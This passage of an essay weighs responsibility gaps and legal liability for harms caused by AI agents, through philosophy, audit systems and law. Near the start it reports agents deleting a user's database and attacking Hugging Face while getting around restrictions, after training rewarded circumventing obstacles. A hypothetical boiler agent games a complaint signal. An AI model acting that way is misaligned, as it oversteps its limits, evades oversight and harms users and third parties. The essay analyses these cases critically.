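OpenAI was also fairly open. It gave METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, about 1,300 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned, and the groups published their own analysis. But Forlini notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so outsiders did not check its account of the signals it missed in May and June. OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the models either. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes the company's report for including none of its employees' reasoning. This is a serious omission if the aim is answerability, because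 Hugging Face can read what the agents were doing in July but not why the people on call in June thought the test could continue.

### Human choices and acts that nobody chose

Both incidents can support either side of the debate about responsibility gaps. Nobody at Replit wanted the agent to delete Lemkin's data, and nobody at OpenAI told a model to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". Someone who agrees with Matthias could add that the behaviour was learned. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that this may have contributed to their later behaviour.

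If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for blame, the unpredictability of the particular act is not much of an excuse in either the Replit or the OpenAI case. An agent that can change a live database can delete it, and separating the two databases was a standard precaution that Replit adopted within days. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to break into computer systems, so a break-in was the obvious risk to guard against. By late May, its staff had also seen agents getting around their restrictions. They couldn't have known that Hugging Face would be the target, but they didn't need to know that to stop the test.

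This second reading is more convincing for these two incidents, though they are easy cases. In each, one company controlled almost everything and left out a precaution that looks basic in hindsight. Both companies also had reasons to accept responsibility quickly. Replit needed to reassure its customers, and a refund cost it little. Companies that keep quiet after an incident don't make the news, so we can't estimate from these examples how often companies come forward.

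The better evidence for a gap comes from inside OpenAI. One team saw the agents misbehave in May, the on-call staff judged a different alert in June, and the leaders of the July response didn't have all the information. Perhaps no single employee knew enough to be culpable for the break-in, even though the company as a whole did. OpenAI could have prevented this by getting such warnings to someone with the authority to stop the tests, so it is fair to hold the company responsible. It is much harder to say how much blame the engineer who let the test run on 27 June deserves.

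## Whether responsibility can be divided among the parties

OpenAI was one company and could have combined what its employees knew. In the invoice case, the model developer, the agent builder, the firm and the lookup provider were separate companies that never made a decision as a group. If each of them did something small that helped the money reach the fraudster, perhaps no responsibility is missing and we only have to work out each company's share.

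### Many hands or a collective agent

Joan Llorca Albareda defends a view of this kind in *Uncovering the gap*. AI seems to create a gap because people lose control to a new sort of agent, so the argument goes through the possible views of what sort of agent an AI system is:

1. If it is a moral agent that can be responsible, we should understand it as a responsible collective agent, as some philosophers understand companies.
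2. If it is a moral agent that cannot be responsible, only the people behind it can be, and we face the problem of many hands.
3. If it is not a moral agent at all, we face the same problem.

Llorca Albareda accepts that AI gives people new things to be responsible for, such as huge databases and the criteria used in training. Llorca Albareda also accepts that AI has more impact than other technologies because AI systems are so numerous and widespread. But on this view, the underlying moral problems are old.

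Since few people think today's agents can be responsible for anything, in practice the argument leads to the problem of many hands. It is weakest here because it relies on the assumption that people's shares of responsibility, however hard to tell apart, add up to enough for the harm. Someone who believes in gaps can count every share and still find the total too small. Da Silva gives examples, including a ferry disaster discussed by the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which the responsibility of all the individuals together seems too small for what happened. The ferry case involved no learning system, so it supports the claim that the problem is old, but it also suggests that the old problem includes real gaps.

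Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, work out mathematically when a group decision leaves a responsibility gap. They call a person responsible for an outcome if, at some point beforehand, that person could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. One of their examples is the procedure for launching American nuclear missiles, in which the president gives the order and two officers then turn keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because each could have stopped the launch. If the president decides not to strike back after an attack, nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate, because the president could not have ensured that both officers would turn their keys. It seems wrong to excuse the president in this case, and Naumov and Tao mention another definition under which the president would be responsible.

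They prove that a procedure has no responsibility gaps if and only if, however events unfold, one person can at some point settle the outcome alone. For example, a university dean can either make an unpopular decision or pass it to a committee. The dean is responsible even if the committee decides, but no committee member is, because no single vote guarantees the outcome. The firm in the invoice case resembles the dean because it could have checked and paid the invoice itself.

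When people lack information, Naumov and Tao also require that the person knew how to prevent the outcome. Someone who draws the short straw could have drawn the long one, but she didn't know which it was. The firm can't use this excuse, because telephoning every supplier before paying would have worked without anyone knowing which account number was false.

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows that a group can avoid sharing responsibility for an outcome only if one person makes the decision alone. This is awkward for anyone who designs safeguards, because some safeguards work by dividing a decision. Requiring two signatures on a large payment, for example, makes fraud harder because neither signatory can make the payment alone.

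In *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, Wood (2024) thinks armies will rarely face this difficulty because, even with autonomous weapons, a human will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy them and for everything that follows from it. But the companies in the invoice case lack an army's chain of command.

### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

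Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further and present a proof that in some groups of people and agents, no acceptable division of responsibility is possible. They call this the Accountability Incompleteness Theorem. It rests on four axioms about what an acceptable division would be:

- Attributability: a party can have a share only if what it did changed the probability of the outcome.
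- Foreseeability Bound: a party's share cannot be larger than the probability of the outcome, given what the party did and knew at the time.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one party's share must reach some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to exactly 1.

The theorem applies when people and sufficiently autonomous agents form a feedback loop, in which each party influences the next and the last influences the first. Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate an agent's autonomy by multiplying its executive autonomy (how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve) by its epistemic autonomy (how much of what it believes is independent of what its supervisor believes). In one of their invented examples, a diagnostic model scores 0.30 and 0.85, which gives it an autonomy of about 0.26.

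A loop's autonomy level is that of its least autonomous agent. If this level is above 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of parties in the smallest loop, no division of responsibility satisfies all four axioms. The threshold is 0.5 for two parties, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

Suppose the firm adds a screening agent that decides which invoices look safe. The invoice agent pays those invoices, and the clerk's corrections change what the screening agent lets through next time. One person and two agents now form a loop. If both agents have an autonomy of 0.8, the leftover share follows in four steps:

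1. According to the proof, no party can foresee the loop's outcome with a probability above 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
2. By the Foreseeability Bound, no party can bear more than 0.2 of the responsibility.
3. Three shares of 0.2 make 0.6.
4. Completeness requires 1, so 0.4 is left over.

Nobody outside the loop can take the remaining 0.4, because the proof concerns an outcome that only the parties inside the loop can influence. Two of the three shares would go to software, so if only people can be responsible, only the clerk's 0.2 can be assigned and 0.8 is left over.

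An autonomy of 0.8 is extremely high. Neither of the two numbers can be above 1, so at least 80% of such an agent's actions must fall outside what its supervisor would approve, even though the threshold for approval is low. If the agent has ten possible actions, an action counts as approved as long as the supervisor would choose it more than 5% of the time. A firm would switch off an invoice agent if four out of five of its actions were unapproved. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 simulated groups, not on real agents, and say that this shows only that the model is internally consistent.

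The theorem also doesn't apply to the original invoice case, in which the clerk read a summary the next morning and nothing she did affected that month's payments. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that people can always divide the responsibility when there is no loop, however autonomous the agent is.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also conclude that audits and oversight boards cannot close the gap as long as the agents' autonomy stays the same. But better information can lower an agent's autonomy on their measure. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 for executive autonomy and 0.89 for epistemic autonomy, giving a product of about 0.8. If a new display lets the clerk see what the agent is relying on, and the epistemic score falls to 0.7, the product drops to 0.63 and the gap disappears. They count this as a reduction in autonomy, not as better oversight, though the agent may behave exactly as before.

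### Rare harms and common ones

The Foreseeability Bound gives strange results even without a loop or a machine. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting someone on the way home, and does. The bound allows him at most 0.01 of the responsibility. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, so the other 0.99 would belong to nobody. But few people are more clearly responsible than this driver, so at least one of the two axioms must be wrong.

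Anyone who holds people responsible for taking risks, as Himmelreich and the handbook chapter do, will reject the bound, because even a small chance of a terrible accident can be too great a risk to take. Tibebu and Shemtaga support the bound with the tort-law idea that a defendant should pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. But the probability that someone caused a harm is different from the probability, beforehand, that the harm would occur. Once the driver has hit someone, he almost certainly caused the injury, however unlikely the injury was when he set off.

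The same example undermines their claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold. To prove the claim, they assume that the probabilities the parties could foresee add up to at least 1, but for rare harms these probabilities usually add up to less.

The proof's derivation of the 0.2 limit also contains a mistake. It goes from the claim that a party's knowledge can remove at most 20% of the uncertainty about the outcome to the claim that the party can give the outcome a probability of at most 20%. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because people can often predict a common event without knowing anything about the particular case.

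The firm with 10,000 invoices a month shows the problem. If one payment in every 1,000 goes wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong payment in a month is over 99.99%. The clerk can predict this without knowing what the two agents are doing. Under the bound, each of the three parties could bear nearly all the responsibility for this outcome, so none need be left unassigned. The main proof leaves out the outcome's base rate, meaning how often it happens anyway, though a related inequality in an appendix to the paper includes it.

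For one particular payment, however, the base rate is only 0.001. Unless a party had special warning, its share could be no larger than about that, and three such shares would leave 0.997 unassigned, even if the agents had very little autonomy. The size of the gap therefore depends largely on how common the harm is and how broadly we describe it, which brings back the dispute over whether people must foresee the particular instance or only the kind of harm. On the first view, there are gaps nearly everywhere, and on the second there are hardly any.

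The proof also wrongly excludes everyone outside the loop, including the fraudster and the agent builder, who seem most likely to deserve the missing 0.4. Tibebu and Shemtaga exclude outsiders on the grounds that nothing they do can change the rules by which the parties inside behave. But the agent builder wrote some of those rules, and the fraudster changed the information the rules work on by editing the lookup.

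Completeness is also doubtful, because it rules out blameless accidents in advance, such as the harm done by Simpson and Müller's drug when it meets its standard. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the axiom by arguing that a framework has failed if it leaves part of the responsibility unassigned. They also consider a weaker version. If the shares had to add up to only 0.5, the threshold for three parties would rise from 0.67 to 0.83, and the loop with an autonomy of 0.8 would fall below it and no longer be a problem. They also appeal to joint and several liability, but under that rule each defendant can owe the whole sum, which suggests that shares can add up to more than 1.

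### Degrees of responsibility with no fixed total

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure responsibility by degrees that need not add up to a fixed total. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the party's own act decisive. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters who chose the winner has a degree of 1, because any of them could have changed the result alone. If the candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before a single voter could change the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

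In the invoice case, the agent builder could have stopped the £40,000 payment by comparing the two account numbers, the firm by requiring approval for new accounts, and the lookup provider by calling the supplier. Each therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the total is 3. The total would be lower if they had needed one another's help to stop the payment.

| What it would have taken to stop the payment | Other changes needed first (k) | Each party's degree | Total for three parties |
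|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three parties acting | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Any two of them acting | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| All three acting | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |

Dividing the first row by three to make it total 1 would be a mistake when deciding whom to blame, because one party's share doesn't reduce another's, as Baum and colleagues point out about answerability. Compensation is different because the supplier should get its £40,000 back only once, so a court that splits the loss needs shares that add up to 1.

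Suppose ten reviewers all let a bad payment through. If any one of them could have stopped it, the measure gives each a degree of responsibility of 1. If stopping it took six objections, each has a degree of only 1/6. A firm could therefore lower every reviewer's degree of responsibility by requiring more objections to stop a payment, even though this would probably let more bad payments through.

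Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame also depends on what people believed. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and nobody knows who. The man with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, the degree of responsibility he should have expected. By this measure, a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous has no blame if we go by what she believed, but may have a lot if we go by what she ought to have known.

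Blame in this sense also shrinks when a harm is unlikely, so the drunk driver would get a low score here too. But the scores aren't shares of a total, so one party's low score doesn't require anyone else's to be higher. The score is also not quite what we ordinarily mean by blame, because, as Chockler and Halpern point out, it leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them. They write that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that to judge whether he acted wrongly we would also have to consider what else he could have done.

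### What records and audits can establish

To calculate anyone's degree of responsibility, we have to know what happened. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that collects the evidence and does the calculation. Each person or agent signs its messages with a digital key, lists the earlier messages it was acting on, and states what effect it intends. The system then seals the messages in a record that nobody can alter without leaving traces.

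After an accident, Audita first sets aside the commands that had no effect. It grades the rest using Chockler and Halpern's measure, and reruns the events without each suspected cause to check that the harm becomes less likely. It also compares each party's conduct with a list of duties. A party counts as culpable only if it broke a duty and helped cause the harm.

Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of language models that solved school maths problems. Its responsibility scores had an average error of 0.16, compared with 0.59 for a language model that identified a culprit from the log. They also simulated 300 accidents in which nobody was at fault. Audita assigned no blame in any of them, while the language model selected a culprit every time, even though "none" was an option.

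These results are limited evidence about blame. Du and Chen worked out the correct scores from Chockler and Halpern's definition and their own list of duties, so they tested how well Audita applies that theory, not whether the theory is right. All the accidents were simulated. The exact reruns also require models that give the same output every time. With models that run on another company's servers, Audita can only estimate how much difference a cause made.

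In another test, a dishonest insider arranged for an innocent party's ordinary message to trigger the harm. The innocent party was a genuine cause of the harm in all 600 simulated incidents, but Audita never found it culpable, because it had broken no duty.

The verdict therefore depends heavily on the list of duties. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but not the causal facts, the finding on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. It would also change in the invoice case, where the agent did its duty if that was to confirm bank details with the lookup, but not if it was to stop whenever two account numbers differed. Even a perfect record of the payment cannot show which duty the builder should have given the agent. Du and Chen accept this and offer Audita's findings as evidence for courts, insurers and regulators, not as a division of legal liability.

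Audita might also have identified the wrong party as responsible, because it assumes that nobody steals keys. If suppliers had signed their changes to the lookup with digital keys and the fraudster had stolen a key instead of a password, the record would have shown the supplier redirecting its own payment.

Even the causal findings depend on people's choices. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains that something can be a cause in one model of the events and not in another, and that there isn't necessarily a right model. An investigator who leaves smoking out of a model of lung cancer can't find that smoking caused it. If an investigator's model of the invoice case includes the agent's messages but not the builder's decision to leave out a comparison, the builder will not appear among the causes. Halpern considers this dependence on the model an advantage, because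 people then have to argue openly about which model is better. That is reasonable if all the parties can take part, but the company that designs the record will often have already chosen most of the variables.

Hu and colleagues would base each party's share of responsibility on how much it raised the probability of the harm, and would count that share only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. They assign any remainder to institutions such as regulators and standards bodies, so that the shares always add up to 1. But they also say an institution bears the remainder only if it had the authority and capacity to deal with the problem and failed to do so. If no institution meets that condition, nobody bears the remainder, which leaves a responsibility gap.

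Hu and colleagues also accept that records cannot show what a party should have foreseen, what authority it had or what it was obliged to do. People have to decide these things, and Hu and colleagues want them to write down their decisions before putting an agent to work. Written decisions would have made the invoice case much easier to judge, but they might not have been needed, because a builder who had thought of writing "stop if the account numbers differ" would probably have programmed the agent's software to do it.

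## How the law assigns liability for what agents do

A court has to decide who bears the £40,000 loss even if it can't decide who is to blame. If it orders nobody to pay, the loss stays with whoever suffered it.

### Who could sue whom over the invoice

The supplier's simplest claim is for an unpaid debt, and it has nothing to do with AI. The supplier delivered its goods, the firm agreed to pay for them, and paying a stranger doesn't normally settle a debt. The firm therefore still owes £40,000, even if it took every possible precaution. The firm might reply that the supplier let a criminal steal its password, and some courts might then put part of the loss on the supplier. Otherwise the firm pays twice, and the remaining question is whether it can recover the money from the companies behind its agent.

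| Type of claim | Who might sue whom | What the claimant must prove | Where the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt under a contract | Supplier against firm | That it delivered the goods and the firm hasn't paid | The supplier may have been careless with its password |
| Agency | Payment service against firm, if the firm disowns the payment | That the payment was within the authority the firm gave | The firm may show that it gave no such authority |
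| Negligence | Firm against agent builder, lookup provider or model developer | A duty of care, carelessness, causation and loss | Carelessness and causation may be hard to prove, and the loss is purely financial |
| Product liability | Firm against agent builder or model developer | A defect that caused the loss | The claimant is a business that has lost only money |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Firm against whoever carried on the activity | That the activity is unusually dangerous | Paying invoices isn't |

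These rules vary between countries, so the table is only a rough guide. The last row covers activities such as blasting with explosives, where people must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. A footnote in *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) mentions legal scholar Renee Henson's proposal to treat AI this way. That might suit an agent that runs a chemical plant, but it would be a poor fit for one that pays bills.

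### Companies that act through software

Agency law makes a company answer for people who act on its behalf. When a purchasing manager orders a van, the company has to pay for it if she had authority to order it or the company gave the seller good reason to think she did. Vicarious liability makes a company responsible for harm its employees carelessly cause at work. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be an agent or an employee in the legal sense. Courts can reach much the same result by treating it as equipment the company uses to act.

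In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly replied that passengers could claim the discount after they had travelled. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages.

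The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. It also didn't have to resolve Löhr's puzzle about whether a chatbot's owner has made the chatbot's promises, because carelessly giving a customer false information was enough for liability.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent is a software company. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform without success, and claims that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which could make it their agent under anti-discrimination law. In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to cover other applicants aged 40 and over. That claim concerns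 the tools' effects, so Mobley doesn't have to prove that Workday meant to discriminate. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated.

If other courts accept the theory, a company that takes over a customer's decisions could be directly liable to the people those decisions affect. The lookup provider in the invoice case did much less, because it only supplied a number. The agent builder is closer to Workday, but anti-discrimination law has its own definition of an agent and may not be a good guide to liability for lost payments.

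### Proving that someone was careless

To recover its money through a negligence claim, the firm would have to show that another company caused the loss by failing to take reasonable care. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, describes the Learned Hand test, which some American courts use to define reasonable care. Under this test, leaving out a precaution is careless only if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

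The firm with 10,000 invoices a month expected to lose about £2,000 a month to wrong payments. Suppose a call to a supplier takes five minutes and staff cost £20 an hour. Calling before every payment would cost nearly £17,000 a month, so it wouldn't be careless to skip those calls. If only 50 invoices a month involve a new account, calling about those would cost around £83, which would be worth it if the calls prevented even a twentieth of the losses. A few lines of code to compare the two account numbers would be cheaper still.

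The test therefore gives a fairly definite answer when people can estimate the risk. When they can't, Königs's difficulty about new technology remains. A company might have no idea how often its agent will act on false information from a lookup, and a court would then have to decide whether the company should have found out.

Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. Even if the model developer trained its model badly, a better model might also have paid the fraudster. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule that some courts use when a doctor's mistake has reduced a patient's chance of recovery. The doctor pays for the lost chance, calculated as the full damages multiplied by the probability that the mistake made the difference.

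Suppose tests show that a well-trained model would have stopped the payment in 40 runs out of 100, and the actual model would never have stopped it. The firm lost a 40% chance of keeping its £40,000, so under the lost-chance rule the developer would owe £16,000. Under the usual rule, the firm would get nothing, because it would have to show that better training would probably have prevented the loss, and a 40% chance is too low. The lost-chance rule may suit cases about agents better than medical cases, because researchers can rerun an agent to measure the chance but can't rerun a patient's illness. They would need a well-trained model for comparison, though, and the developer may be the only company able to build one.

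Even a careless company may not have to pay. Many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially when the parties have no contract. The firm has contracts with the builder and the lookup provider, but those may limit what it can recover, and it may have no contract with the model developer.

People can also sue for some harms under American product liability law. Manufacturers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, such as a crack in one bottle of a batch. For design defects, which affect every unit, the claimant generally has to show that the manufacturer could reasonably have made the product safer, so much of the dispute is again about whether the manufacturer took enough care. Herbosch explains that courts would usually treat a model's bad outputs as design defects, because they come from training rather than a faulty part. He proposes treating poor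 training data as a manufacturing defect, so that developers would be liable without fault.

The proposal would help victims, but the analogy is strained. A cracked bottle differs from what its maker intended, whereas bad training data affects every copy of the model, as a design flaw does. The analogy works better if the developer set a standard for its data and some of the data fell short. If the developer got the data it wanted and that data turned out to be unsuitable, the mistake looks like one of design. Lawmakers could still impose strict liability for it, but they would need a better reason than its resemblance to a manufacturing defect.

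### California's AB 316

A company could turn Matthias's argument into a legal defence by telling the court that its AI caused the harm on its own. California has banned this defence since 1 January 2026, when *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by the bill AB 316, took effect. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system did so autonomously. The state Assembly approved the final version of the bill by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

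But AB 316 bans only the crudest version of the argument. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The agent builder couldn't argue in its defense that the agent chose to pay the fraudster, but it could argue that no reasonable builder would have foreseen a false lookup. Matthias's own argument relies largely on this lack of foreseeability. The claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

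The statute covers all AI software. It has no separate rule for component suppliers, though a model developer clearly counts as someone who developed AI. It also has no rule about control after sale. The lookup provider probably falls outside the statute because it ran an ordinary database, but it could still be liable for carelessness under the general law.

### The EU's new product liability rules

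The EU has gone much further for physical injuries and some damage to property. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date, and the old rules still apply to earlier ones.

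Suppose a household agent controls a boiler through a plugin. It learns that the family complains less when the water is very hot, so it raises the temperature, and the water scalds a child. Under the directive, her parents would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

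The agent counts as a product because the directive covers software, whether it runs on a device, in the cloud or as a subscription service. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A recital, which explains the directive's articles but is not binding, adds that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. This conflicts with Matthias's original conclusion about liability but does not affect his view about blame.

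Matthias also thought that makers lose control of learning machines once customers start to use them, but the directive treats a product as under its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, unless it came from software under their control or from the lack of a necessary safety update. Most agent builders update their products regularly, so this defence will seldom help them.

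If the builder included the boiler plugin or advertised it as part of the product, it is liable for the plugin's defects alongside the plugin's maker. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a smart television sold as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company. But a builder isn't responsible for a plugin just because it made connecting one technically possible. If the family found the plugin themselves, the parents may have to sue its maker instead.

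This could leave a gap if the agent and the plugin each worked properly and only the combination was dangerous. The directive narrows that gap by requiring courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products people will use with the product in question. A household agent that accepts any boiler plugin without limiting the temperature might therefore be defective in itself.

A model developer can be liable as the maker of a component if its model was defective and made the whole agent defective. It has a defence if the defect came from the design or instructions of the agent's builder. Open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

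One remaining defence resembles the argument for a responsibility gap. A manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer's own ignorance isn't enough. The defence also fails if experts could have discovered that the agent might learn to overheat the water, even if nobody could have predicted this particular scalding. Member states may remove the defence for particular types of product when the public interest justifies it.

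Warnings don't transfer responsibility as easily as Matthias's footnote and Sparrow suggest. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Its liability to the victim also doesn't shrink when a criminal exploits a weakness in the product, though it can shrink if the victim was careless.

The directive also reduces the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside a model. Once the parents have made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the parents can show that the defect or link is likely. They don't have to explain how the model works. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

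If several companies are liable, each can owe the full amount, which lawyers call joint and several liability. Suppose the child's damages are €90,000, three companies are equally liable and one of them is bankrupt. If each owed only its own third, she would receive €60,000. Under joint and several liability, her parents can collect all €90,000 from either of the other two, without waiting for the companies to settle their shares. The company that pays can then try to recover contributions from the others. A small software maker can agree in advance that the company using its component won't ask it to contribute.

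### Harms the directive leaves out

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The supplier in the invoice case can't claim because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. A self-employed cleaner who missed a £400 payment is a natural person, but she couldn't claim for a purely financial loss either. In Matthias's examples, the executive couldn't recover the cost of her missed meeting, but the child injured by the robot dog would be covered. Jason Lemkin's deleted database would fall outside the directive even if he lived in the EU, because he used the data for business.

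The lookup raises another problem because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. It therefore might not cover a false record in a database, even if it covers the database software. Victims of harms the directive excludes have to rely on contracts, negligence and other national rules.

Liability without fault also doesn't cover every harm. A product can be as safe as people are entitled to expect and still hurt someone, like the malaria drug in Simpson and Müller's example. A patient who hallucinates because of the drug might get nothing under the directive, although member states may set up compensation funds for people who can't get damages from a liable company.

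The directive does much more for compensation than for answerability, and it leaves culpability almost entirely open. If the scalded child wins, the court will have decided that the agent was unsafe and that the builder must pay, but not whether an engineer ignored a warning or everyone did their best. Disclosure may give her parents part of the explanation they want, but the company could settle early and reveal very little.

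In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It covered AI software but left most questions about component suppliers' duties, and makers' duties after a sale, to other laws. Its main purpose was to help victims with evidence. According to Herbosch, once a victim had proved the defendant's fault and the harm, a court would have presumed that one caused the other. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

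The loss of that proposal matters most for harms such as the invoice payment, where product liability does not help. The proposal might have spared the firm from having to argue about what a better-trained model would have done, though the firm would still have had to prove that another company was at fault.

### Two German courts on AI summaries

Munich Regional Court I (2026) had to decide who was responsible for a false statement that no human wrote. In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publisher and the German word for "scam" saw an AI summary that confirmed the accusation. Google's autocomplete suggested the search. The summary had mixed up the publisher with other companies, and none of the pages it linked to made the connection.

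The court granted a preliminary injunction on 28 May against most of the disputed statements. It held that the summary was Google's own statement and not just a display of search results. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to the public, and "only it has influence" over how it works. Google argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI and can check the links. The court replied that being able to check a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it, and that a summary would be of little use if readers had to check every link.

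Part of the court's reasoning resembles the philosophical debate. The court argued that holding Google liable only for obvious violations would leave a gap in protection, because the publisher couldn't sue the linked websites for something they hadn't written. That gap is a good reason to let the publisher sue Google, but it isn't evidence that Google was careless. German law doesn't require fault for an injunction of this kind, and the court didn't award damages.

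In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Days later, another court, LG Berlin II (2026), took a different approach to a complaint from part of a perfume group about AI-generated content on imitation scents. As Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains, the court rejected the trademark and unfair competition claims. It regarded the summaries as third-party information that the search company had processed, not as the company's own advertising.

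The decisions suggest that German law is unsettled. They don't flatly contradict each other, because one concerned damage to a company's reputation and the other concerned trademarks and competition. In June, Google was also set to appeal the Munich ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

The Munich argument from control is easiest to apply when one company does everything, as Google did when it supplied the model, built the search feature and offered it to the public. In the invoice case, no company was the only one with influence over the agent. The argument supports holding the firm to a payment that its own agent made, but it provides no rule for how the firm and its suppliers should divide the loss.

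### How far liability should reach

Herbosch thinks existing law can handle today's agents with a few adjustments. He would generally hold developers liable because they choose the training data and safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety through their prices. He thinks users should bear more responsibility when they understand the risks, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate. He accepts that complex systems may be hard for users to understand and for victims to challenge.

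This is convincing for a product with one developer, but less so for an agent whose parts come from several providers. The model developer, the builder and the lookup provider could each plausibly say that another company was better placed to prevent the loss. Gabison and Xian's point that users may be unable to notice or correct a defect also applies to builders, who often can't inspect the model they use. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* goes further and argues that the legal system was built for human operators and hasn't yet answered these questions.

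The invoice case supports a position in between. Contract law readily identifies someone who must pay the supplier, but the model developer may be able to avoid paying for bad training that it alone could have corrected. This gap matters for safety as well as fairness. Suppose a precaution costs a developer £50,000 a year and prevents two losses of £40,000 each, for a net saving of £30,000. If victims succeed in only half their claims, the developer expects to save only £40,000 in damages, so it has no financial reason to take the precaution.

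Wider liability also has drawbacks. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce among the opponents of AB 316. Grünecker warns that making search companies liable for every AI summary could lead them to restrict content too much. Herbosch worries that full liability for early mistakes could delay useful AI systems. Early users may help make later versions safer for everyone, but the developer can't charge the people who benefit later. Herbosch therefore thinks society should sometimes bear part of the risk.

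The European Parliament and Council expect the opposite economic effect, arguing that clearer rules will encourage companies and consumers to adopt AI. Neither side offers much evidence for its prediction. The Munich court reasonably noted that Google hadn't shown that liability would make AI in search impossible, but this doesn't show that the costs would be small.

### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create duties for agents that act for consumers. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026 as part of a package (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). The bill would also require large online platforms to let people use AI agents from other companies, for example to shop or manage their accounts. Goodman thinks such agents could counter the platforms' power (*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray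 Into Agentic AI Regulation*, 2026).

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that agents, and in effect their providers, would have to follow users' instructions, avoid foreseeable harm, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and keep auditable records in real time. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove them from the register or seek penalties. Users couldn't waive these duties.

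These duties would help courts decide what a careful provider should have done, which they already have to do in negligence cases. But the bill doesn't settle when an agent's actions legally bind its user or who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. Davis Wright Tremaine imagines a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. The bill leaves open whether she, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider should bear the cost. It also wouldn't cover the invoice agent, which works for a business rather than for a consumer on a large platform.

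The bill was before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in July. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Another Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, deals with liability more directly. It has separate provisions on developers and deployers, and would let people sue under federal law.

### Crimes that nobody intended

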